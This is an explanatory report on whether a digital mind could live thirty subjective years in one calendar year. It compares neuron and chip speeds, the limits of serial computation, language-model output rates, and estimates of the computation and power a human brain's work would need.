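# Could a digital mind live a lifetime in a year, and how much power would it need?

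## What would it mean to live a lifetime in a year?

A digital mind is a computer program that can do what a human mind does. Its makers might copy a particular person's brain or train a learning program from scratch. Either way, the program would run faster on a machine that does more operations per second. A digital mind might therefore think faster than a person and get through years of thought in weeks of ordinary time.

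If a machine did everything a thirty-year-old's brain had done, but thirty times faster, it could in principle go through the same thirty years of experience in one year. Testing this claim requires measuring two kinds of time. Subjective time is how much thinking or experience the mind has had, in units of normal human time. Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the outside world. The speed-up factor is subjective time divided by wall-clock time, so it is 30 for thirty years in one year.

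Most versions of this claim involve much larger speed-ups. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that computers would probably come to pulse about a million times faster than the brain (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*), though he was comparing components rather than lifetimes. Marvin Minsky made the comparison with a lifetime explicit in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He imagined artificial "mind-children" that think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year and an hour as long as a human life. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, describes a copied brain that runs at ten thousand times human speed and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra comes closest to a factor of thirty. As Steven Byrnes recounts in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*,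 she counts growing up as 30 "subjective years", which a tenfold speed-up would fit into three calendar years.

A factor of thirty would use only about one part in 33,000 of Good's million, and much of the claim's appeal comes from that margin. But the same comparison led Good to warn that a machine of very high intelligence would need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Benjamin Kuipers (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, likewise grants electronics a lead of six to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in speed, but adds that the brain is many orders of magnitude more parallel than any computer anyone could then build. Fast parts can produce a fast mind only if there are enough of them and they can keep each other supplied with data.

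### What has to go right

To fit thirty years of life into one year, the hardware must do thirty seconds' worth of the brain's work every wall-clock second for a year. People who simulate networks of neurons usually give the inverse figure, called the real-time factor, which is the number of seconds of computing it takes to simulate one second of brain activity. A simulation with a real-time factor of 10 is ten times slower than a brain. Living thirty years in one year requires a real-time factor of about 0.033.

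Experience also has to arrive fast enough, and the outside world does not speed up along with the chips. *On the potential of superfast minds* gives the example of a dropped teacup, which a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could watch fall for several hours. (A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, so a little over one hour is more accurate.) At thirty times human speed, the same fall would seem to take about twelve seconds. That is tolerable, but a colleague who needed a minute to answer a question would seem to take half an hour.

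Kuipers tells a story in which a fast mind's life goes wrong even though its hardware works perfectly. His laboratory finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, and everyone leaves the computers on and goes to celebrate. The AI runs at a million times human speed, so by noon on Monday it has lived more than 8,200 subjective years, and Kuipers suggests, half joking, that it has more than likely gone insane from boredom. He then imagines that the AI might instead amuse and educate itself with phenomena that happen at electronic speed, including the company of other minds like itself. In this picture, a fast mind can have a full life to the extent that its surroundings are also fast.

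Finally, the learner has to gain as much from its experience as a person would. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. If a program had a tenth of a person's sample efficiency, and learning added up evenly, thirty subjective years would teach it as much as a person learns by age three. To learn as much as a thirty-year-old within a year, it would need three hundred subjective years of experience, and so a speed-up factor of 300.

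Minsky cites Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests of what they remembered. Nobody retained more than about 2 bits a second for any extended period. At that rate, sixteen hours a day for thirty years comes to about 1.3 billion bits, or 160 megabytes. To store as much in one year, a learner would have to retain 40 bits a second, day and night, which is far slower than a disk drive can write. But Landauer's figure covers only what people can reproduce in a test. Minsky concedes that the experiments do not much resemble real life, and that nobody has a well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing. Such skills presumably make up much of what separates an adult from an infant.

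None of this settles whether a digital mind would feel anything. Minsky dismissed the view that machines must lack some vital ingredient, because he thought every proof of it assumed its conclusion. Many philosophers disagree with him. "Subjective time" here is a measure of how much thinking the mind does, so the calculations are the same whether or not the mind experiences anything.

### Twenty, thirty and eighty years

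If the digital mind runs for one year of wall-clock time, the speed-up factor equals the number of years lived. Twenty years brings a person to early adulthood, thirty is the age Cotra uses, and eighty is roughly a whole life. The factor is lower if only waking hours count. If a person is awake for sixteen hours a day, thirty years contain twenty years of waking time, so a machine that ran continuously and skipped sleep would need a factor of only 20.

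| Years lived in one year | Factor, all hours | Factor, waking hours only | Wall-clock time per subjective day, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 13 | 72 minutes |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 48 minutes |
| 80 | 80 | 53 | 18 minutes |

Sixteen waking hours a day is an assumption, and it is too high for small children, who sleep much more than eight hours. The discount also assumes that sleep is idle time. If a sleeping brain does work that the waking mind relies on, such as sorting the day's memories, then a digital mind that closely resembled a brain would have to do that work too, and the higher factor would apply. Counting all hours is safer, and Cotra does the same, rounding thirty years to a billion seconds with sleep included. The choice changes the answer by a third, which is small compared with most other uncertainties about digital minds.

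### A copied adult or a learner that starts from nothing

The mind that lives through this year could be a copy of an adult or a new mind that starts with no knowledge. The copy would begin with everything the original person knew and gain thirty more years of experience, so a copy of a thirty-year-old would end the year with the memories of a sixty-year-old. The new mind would have to acquire an adult's abilities within the year.

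A digital copy of an adult continues that person's life only if it is a brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

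How much detail the copy needs is an open question. Minsky argued that it should not need much, because each system in an organism has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in the smaller systems beneath it. Copying what each part does to the others should therefore be enough. This seems right as far as it goes, but it does not establish which details can be left out. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's cells other than neurons), hormones and signalling peptides among the things that might matter, and treat the question as one for experiment.

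No one is close to copying a person, either. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a small worm and for adult fruit flies. No method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reconstructing the wiring in recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

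A learner that starts from nothing avoids all of this because nobody has to scan anything, but its year is harder. In Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil explains that engineers who simulate the neocortex, the brain's outermost layer, must also educate it, or it will behave like a newborn. Whether the learner becomes an adult within the year depends on its supply of experience and its sample efficiency. A copied adult would still be an adult even if the year were wasted. Byrnes and Cotra both have the learner in mind, while the example of a thesis written in an afternoon is about the copy.

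### The brain in numbers

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Each can make thousands or tens of thousands of connections, called synapses, to other neurons. At one thousand to ten thousand synapses per neuron, the total is between just under 10^14 and just under 10^15. Minsky's figure of a hundred trillion (10^14) is near the bottom of that range.

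Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and each neuron sends perhaps a few a second or less on average. Byrnes guesses 0.1 to 2 a second for the brain's fibres. The average rate affects how much computing is needed because each spike travels to every synapse its neuron feeds. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse is a synaptic event, and a computer that imitates the brain at this level has to look up and process every one. With 10^14 synapses and an average of one spike a second per neuron, each second of thought involves 10^14 synaptic events.

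The usual figure for the brain's power consumption is 20 watts. Byrnes gives it only as "maybe 20W", but a simple calculation supports it. According to the Stanford review, the brain consumes 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy. Someone who lives on 2,000 kilocalories a day uses an average of 97 watts, and 20 to 25 percent of that is 19 to 24 watts.

A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy used by drawing one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. Thirty years is about 263,000 hours, so a brain that draws 20 watts uses about 5.3 million watt-hours in that time, or roughly 5 megawatt-hours (MWh). A machine that used the same energy in one year, or 8,766 hours, would draw a steady 600 watts. That is thirty times the brain's power, but well under what an electric kettle draws. Living faster raises the power a life needs because the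 same energy is used in less time, but it does not by itself increase the total energy.

The 600-watt figure assumes hardware exactly as energy-efficient as the brain. The power needed on real chips depends on how much computing the mind requires. Estimates of that differ widely, so this report uses one set of numbers as a reference case. In the reference case, a mind lives thirty subjective years in one wall-clock year, counting all hours. At human speed it needs 10^15 FLOP/s, which are arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers per second. It has 10^14 synapses, and the computer stores each in one byte. The operation count is the one Cotra used, and the single byte is a convenient assumption.

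Living thirty years in one year requires hardware that delivers 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s throughout the year. That adds up to about 10^24 FLOP, the same total as running the mind at normal speed for thirty years. Storing the synapses takes 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes, at any speed, but a program that reads them as often per simulated second as a brain does must read them thirty times as fast.

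## How much faster are computer components than neurons?

Most arguments for very fast digital minds start by comparing a neuron with a computer chip. A chip works in steps timed by a clock, an electrical signal that repeats a few billion times a second (a few gigahertz, or GHz) on a modern processor. A neuron spikes a few hundred times a second at most. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares a neuron's peak of about 200 spikes a second with a 2 GHz processor and gets a ratio of ten million. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

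Bostrom's figure of 200 spikes a second for neurons is a little low. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) studied brain tissue surgically removed from 24 patients, most of them epileptic. They injected increasingly strong currents into fast-spiking neurons, a type that inhibits its neighbours, until the spikes shrank too much to count. The 92 cells averaged a maximum of 338 spikes a second over half a second, and the fastest reached 641. Using 338 instead of 200 lowers Bostrom's ratio to about six million, which makes little difference to his argument.

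Peak firing rate may not be the right measure of a neuron's speed. The speed of a chain of thought is limited by how long a neuron takes to receive signals, combine them and pass on the result, which we can call a neural step. *Scales*, a chapter of Robin Hanson's book on brain emulations, gives a neuron's reaction time as at least 20 milliseconds. Bostrom's remark that the brain cannot fit much more than a hundred sequential operations into a second implies about 10 milliseconds per step, twice the interval between spikes at his peak rate. Some engineers prefer to treat the brain as a machine that updates once a millisecond. Across this range, a 2 GHz clock ticks between 2 million and 40 million times per neural step.

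Signals also travel much faster in computers. Nerve fibres carry spikes at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board move at about half the speed of light. *Scales* puts the ratio between one million and 300 million. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, gives about two million, which is what you get by dividing a typical signal speed in optical fibre, 200 million metres a second, by 100 metres a second.

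These ratios overstate what faster wiring would do for a brain, because the slow fibres are mostly short. According to AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, local connections with an average length of 0.68 millimetres make up about 80 percent of the brain's wiring. At 0.5 metres a second, a spike crosses one of these connections in 1.4 milliseconds. It crosses a fast fibre five centimetres long in half a millisecond. If a neuron then needs 20 milliseconds to react, instant transmission would shorten the total time by less than a tenth.

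The lead in signal speed also shrinks if the machine is larger than a brain. A machine 100 metres across is more than six hundred times as wide as a head, which cuts a two-million-fold lead to about three thousand. Even so, Bostrom calculated that an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet and send a signal across itself and back in 10 milliseconds. A mind running at thirty times human speed would need that round trip to take a third of a millisecond, which limits a machine using optical fibre to about 33 kilometres across. Real networks add other delays on top of this travel time.

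### From fast parts to a fast mind

Bostrom did not turn his ratio of ten million into a speed-up for minds. The copied brain that writes a thesis in an afternoon is his example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes from his book. He chose speeds of ten thousand and a million to show what a fast mind would be like, and did not calculate either of them from the speed of components. At a million, he writes, an emulation could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours times a million is 913 years.)

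Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculate a speed-up in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of its online supplement. They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second. They write that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if one spike took a thousand transistor operations. They intend the thousand operations as a generous allowance for steps that must happen in sequence, such as a pulse changing strength a thousand times along its route. The same calculation gives a speed-up of about 3,000 times if it uses the peak rate that Wang and colleagues measured.

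Hanson, an economist, bases his estimate on much faster circuits. The fastest he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, more than ten billion times faster than a neuron reacts. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of these cycles, an emulation would run a million times faster than a brain.

All of these estimates have the same form:

*speed-up = component speed ratio ÷ serial steps per neural step*

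The hardware must carry out serial steps one after another because each needs the result of the one before. The table shows results for different numbers of serial steps at each of three ratios of component speed to neuron speed. The first ratio compares a 1 GHz clock with a neural step of one millisecond, the second is Bostrom's, and the third is Hanson's.

| Serial steps per neural step | Speed-up at a ratio of 1 million | Speed-up at a ratio of 10 million | Speed-up at a ratio of 13 billion |
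|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10 million | 13 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 13 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 million |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 130,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 13,000 |

The estimated speed-up varies widely with the number of computer steps needed to match one neuron operation, which nobody has measured. Hanson allows ten times as many steps as Yudkowsky and Soares, yet his million-fold speed-up is a hundred times larger than theirs because he assumes circuits that switch hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor's clock. On a 2 GHz chip, his 10,000 cycles would give a speed-up of about 4,000. His estimate also depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough to use such fast circuits.

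Hanson doesn't expect emulations to run at that speed in practice either. In the summaries he published for *The Age of Em* (2016), he writes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed up to about a million times human speed, but that the typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed. In a later chapter, *Variations*, he describes the first emulations as running near human speed and suggests that typical speeds may slowly fall as cities of emulations grow and signals take longer to cross them.

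Running thirty times faster than a brain requires a much smaller ratio. At Bostrom's ratio, the hardware can perform about 330,000 serial steps for each neural step and still reach that speed. At a ratio of one million, it can perform 33,000. A multiplication takes a few clock cycles, so even 33,000 steps allow thousands of multiplications in a row.

### Why a fast clock is not a fast mind

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of a thousand steps covers only passing a spike on, not the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation took well over a thousand switches in series, as long as engineers built as much of it as possible directly into the circuitry. This is plausible, since biology tends to do many things at once rather than one after another. But the estimate assumes a machine with separate circuits for every part of the brain, and nobody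 has built one.

Every synapse in a brain has its own machinery, so all hundred trillion can work at once. An ordinary processor has far fewer circuits, and each must handle many synapses in turn. Suppose a single 2 GHz core could process one synaptic event per clock tick, which is optimistic. One second of thought in the reference case involves 10^14 events, so the core would need 50,000 seconds, or about fourteen hours, to simulate it. The core would be fifty thousand times slower than a brain, even though its clock is ten million times faster than a neuron. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that signals in the brain cross between 0.18 and 6.4 times 10^14 connections a second. Over that range, the core would take between two and a half hours and nearly four days to simulate one second.

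More circuits would close the gap. A commenter on Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) estimated how much silicon it would take to give every connection in an AI model its own circuit. By his count, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 560,000 circuits that can each multiply and add once per clock tick. A model with 175 billion connections would therefore need the silicon of about 310,000 H100s. It could then run a million or more times faster than a brain that updates a thousand times a second. A mind with 10^14 synapses would need the silicon of about 180 million H100s.

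Fitting thirty years into one takes a thirty-fold speed-up, far less than a million-fold, so each circuit can handle many synapses in turn. A simulated brain that updates a thousand times a second at normal speed would have to update 30,000 times a second. The H100's clock ticks about 58,000 times between those updates, so each circuit could serve 58,000 synapses, and about 3,000 chips would have enough circuits. Running the brain faster would leave fewer ticks between updates, so it would need more circuits. The estimate of 3,000 chips assumes that every circuit receives new data at every tick, which memory on real chips cannot supply, so the number needed could be higher. It also assumes that every synapse is processed at every update, but most synapses in a brain are idle at any given moment, so the number could be lower.

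Erdil's own objection is about these practical delays. On the A100, an earlier Nvidia chip that runs at 1.41 GHz, reading from the nearest cache (a small memory on the chip) takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. AI models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, and around 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks, for one large enough to use most of its computing power.

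This gives the formula a divisor taken from real hardware. If one efficient matrix multiplication did the work of one neural step, the A100 would run 10 times faster than a brain with one-millisecond steps, 50 times faster with five-millisecond steps, and 200 times faster with twenty-millisecond steps. A matrix multiplication is only loosely comparable to a neural step, and a whole brain would not fit on one chip. Even so, the calculation suggests that much of the hardware's apparent lead disappears in ordinary use, so a factor of thirty no longer looks trivially small.

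In chess, a faster clock did not mean faster thinking. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Erdil argues that programs on home computers could also have played at that level, given orders of magnitude more time per move than a grandmaster. On this account, home computers could play well but only slowly, even though their clocks were already a million times faster than neurons. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because the programs searched much less selectively than people and had very little memory.

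Erdil concludes that it is better to compare total computation, in operations per second, than clock speeds. One commenter replied that any figure for the brain's operations per second is itself a guess about how the brain works, and that a program might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations. Another gave up the ratio of ten million as a measure of thinking speed, but was still fairly confident that AIs would someday do a job such as founding a company 10 to 100 times faster than a person, wherever they did not have to wait for other people. Erdil said he would probably agree with a version of this, but he expected the gain to come from more computing power and better software, not from faster clocks. That range includes a factor of thirty, so the dispute is mostly about what would produce the speed.

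### What serial speed is good for

The ability to run serial algorithms quickly supports the clock comparison better than the ratio itself does. Bostrom points out that the brain is so parallel because its parts are slow, and that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to divide among parts working at once. A fast serial machine can run those algorithms. A brain that takes a hundred sequential steps a second takes about 95 billion in thirty years. A 2 GHz processor goes through that many clock cycles in 47 seconds.

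*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument a mathematical form. It compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so extra helpers speed up the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra helpers mostly wait. Both kinds of work may need the same total computation, but adding processors speeds up only the first.

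The formal version uses networks of simple logic circuits. A network's depth is the longest chain of steps from input to answer. A problem is parallel if a network can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and a width that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the size squared. Any other problem is "inherently serial". Liu and colleagues argue that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making decisions in sequence and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. They rely on a widely held but unproven assumption that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps are not parallel in this sense. They concede that the results concern the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may solve most everyday cases or come close enough for practical use.

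This supports the claim that a digital mind could do some things faster than any brain can, as a pocket calculator already does, but it is weaker evidence that one could live a human life quickly. A brain emulation has to follow the brain's method, which runs many operations in parallel and few in sequence, so it gains nothing from algorithms the brain does not use. A digital mind trained from scratch would not have to follow that method. It could make better use of a processor's clock speed if it learned to replace some of the brain's massive parallelism with long chains of fast steps, but nobody knows how much of human thought would allow this.

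Serial speed also matters because, to fit a lifetime into a year, the steps that depend on each other must run faster. What a person does at twenty depends on what happened at ten, so thirty machines that each live one year are not equivalent to one machine that has lived thirty.

### How fast AI models write

Language models let us check these ideas against working systems. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. As Liu and colleagues explain, a standard model performs only a fixed number of steps per token, so it has to write out a long chain of reasoning to work through it. Its speed in tokens per second is therefore also the speed of its serial reasoning.

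At the start of 2024, Erdil calculated a limit of about 50 tokens a second for a large model, based on each token needing 200 matrix multiplications in a row at 100 microseconds each. Many models still run near that speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, at 52.8 tokens a second, with a fast mode about 2.5 times quicker. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's largest model at 78.1. But the limit was not fundamental. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that chips from her company, Cerebras, run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. That is fifteen times Erdil's limit, though it is a vendor's figure for a service that only selected customers could use at first.

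People speak at roughly 150 words a minute (2.5 a second) and read at roughly 240 (4 a second). The comparison below uses Erdil's estimate that 50 tokens correspond to about 20 words.

| Model | Tokens a second | Words a second | Times human speech | Times human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 21 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 31 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 53 | 21 | 13 |
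| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 300 | 120 | 75 |

Thirty times the speed of speech would be 75 words a second, or about 190 tokens a second by Erdil's conversion. Ordinary services are slower than this, but the fastest easily exceeds it. Erdil's conversion is on the low side for English. At the more usual three-quarters of a word per token, all the speeds in words would nearly double.

This does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol thinks a hundred times faster than a person. Output speed, as measured in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, counts only the tokens received after the model starts generating them, so it leaves out the wait before the text begins. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* shows that this wait grows with the length of the input, and that for two GPT-5.6 models it grows more than proportionally.

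A model may also need many tokens to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* describes the model at its highest effort setting as "notably slow per task and very verbose". The model generated 128 million tokens on the company's set of tests, which would take a single copy four weeks of continuous writing at 52.8 tokens a second. Erdil adds that speed trades off against quality, since a smaller model with fewer layers writes faster but usually worse, and a program that picked tokens at random could be faster still.

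Speech is also a poor measure of how much a brain is doing. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour as a whole carries only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather about a billion. In the second it takes to say two words, a person also sees the room, keeps their balance and follows the other person's expression, and almost none of that work appears in the words.

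## How much computation does a second of human thought take?

The reference case assumes that a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at human speed. Cotra's work with that figure drew on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Carlsmith, a colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than thirty experts, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under ten percent.

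An amount of computation that is enough to do what the brain does may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, and that number would be enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic it would take to model how brain cells signal to one another. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only through the signals that the cell sends out. A model that gets those signals right can therefore ignore the rest. Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the core of the estimate is a multiplication:

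*FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per synaptic event*

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The number of synapses is uncertain because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

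The assumed spike rate has changed most since the early estimates, many of which used about 100 spikes a second. Recordings from live brains usually show between 0.01 and 10, and even these may be too high because the methods tend to detect the most active cells. The brain's energy use sets a tighter limit. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the average for the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. Carlsmith gives this evidence the most weight, which seems right because it doesn't depend on which cells an electrode detects.

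The number of FLOP needed to model a synaptic event is as uncertain as the other two inputs combined. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. In a real synapse, channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and the shape of the response can determine whether several inputs together trigger a spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this in 2010. Carlsmith raises the upper figure to 100 to allow for anything else he may have missed. Experiments can't yet narrow the range much, because nobody can record the inputs to all of a neuron's synapses in a live brain.

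The reference case has 10^14 synapses, each receiving an average of one spike per second. Its 10^15 FLOP/s therefore allow ten FLOP per synaptic event, and those ten must also cover everything else the brain does.

### Firing and learning

Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. A brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might look like a small addition. But a program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives, whereas it may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more. The cost then depends on how elaborate the model of a neuron is. Carlsmith gives these examples, scaled up to 100 billion neurons:

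| Model of a neuron | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an AI network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce common firing patterns | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| AI network trained to imitate one detailed simulated neuron | 10 million | 10^21 |

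Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and uses 10^13 to 10^17 for firing as well. The last row is the main evidence against him. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which are common in real neurons, one hidden layer was enough.

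This result is stronger evidence than the general point that biology is complicated, but it does not show that thinking requires 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues present the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might perform as well. They also predicted voltages and spike times very precisely, and the brain may not depend on that precision. Predicting a system can also take more computation than doing anything the system does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but cannot perform a supercomputer's computations.

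Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, might take little computation to model. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one final operation that takes ten FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own ten-FLOP operation, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree cannot have more such operations than inputs, so the total could grow at most about elevenfold.

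But as Carlsmith points out, the argument compares two programs that process every input at every step. A program that processes only the synapses where spikes arrive needs much less computation to begin with. If it still had to update every branch a thousand times a second, a hundred branches per neuron could increase that computation a hundredfold.

Learning takes additional computation, and a mind that is supposed to gain thirty years of experience has to learn. Some of the changes are slow enough to need little computation. Adult mice, for instance, replace only 3 to 5 percent of the small spines on their dendrites in two weeks. Synapses can change strength much faster. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard method for training AI networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them.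 A more elaborate model, in which each synapse keeps several records that fade at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning and counts this among his largest uncertainties.

He does not expect the brain's other signals to add much computation. Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3 percent as much energy. Many chemical signals spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells, so a program could compute them less often and in less detail. Direct electrical connections between neurons are a possible exception, because a program might have to update them at every step.

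### Other routes to a number

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares the mechanistic estimate with estimates from three other methods. The functional method starts with the computation a computer uses to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method starts with the brain's energy supply, and the communication method with how much information the brain's parts exchange.

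| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Detecting edges and motion, as the retina does | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | AI networks that predict the retina's spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | AI networks that classify images, compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Minimum energy for erasing information, on 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
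| Communication | Comparison with one AI chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The estimate from the visual cortex shows how much guesswork the functional method involves. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. For his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that fully human recognition would take a hundred times as much computation and that it uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, though he calls both figures "very made-up". The visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so 10^12 FLOP/s would correspond to between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

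The two communication estimates start from the same idea but differ by at least a factor of 100. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no better than an Nvidia V100, a chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers could perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every connection they could cross per second, and applied that ratio to the brain. But the ratio reflects how engineers balanced computation and communication in those machines, and there is no obvious reason why evolution would have produced the same balance.

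Several of these ranges include 10^15, but this is only mildly reassuring because the estimates rely on guesses about the brain, which is poorly understood.

### Reproducing a particular brain

All of these figures are estimates of the computation needed to match what a brain can do, by any method. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out consciousness and whether the program would count as any particular person. The figures suit a digital mind trained from scratch, which only has to perform as well as a person. A brain emulation also has to reproduce how a particular brain works, so the computation it needs depends on how much of the biology it must include.

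Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation set out a ladder of levels of detail. Carlsmith quotes several of its rough estimates for running a human brain in real time:

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
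| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | The condition of the cell's molecular machinery | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

People usually quote the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, which leaves out simulations at the level of single molecules. The range is so wide because each estimate multiplies three quantities: the number of items the program tracks, the operations each item needs per step, and the steps per second. More detailed simulations track more items and often use shorter steps. For a spiking network, 10^15 items at 10 operations each, a thousand times a second, comes to 10^19. The roadmap gives 10^18, an inconsistency that Carlsmith notes, so its figures are approximate even by its own method.

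In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, participants favoured a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. That is a ten-million-fold range, and the participants were probably not typical of neuroscientists. Still, the poll suggests that the people most interested in copying brains expected to need at least a thousand times more computation than the reference case.

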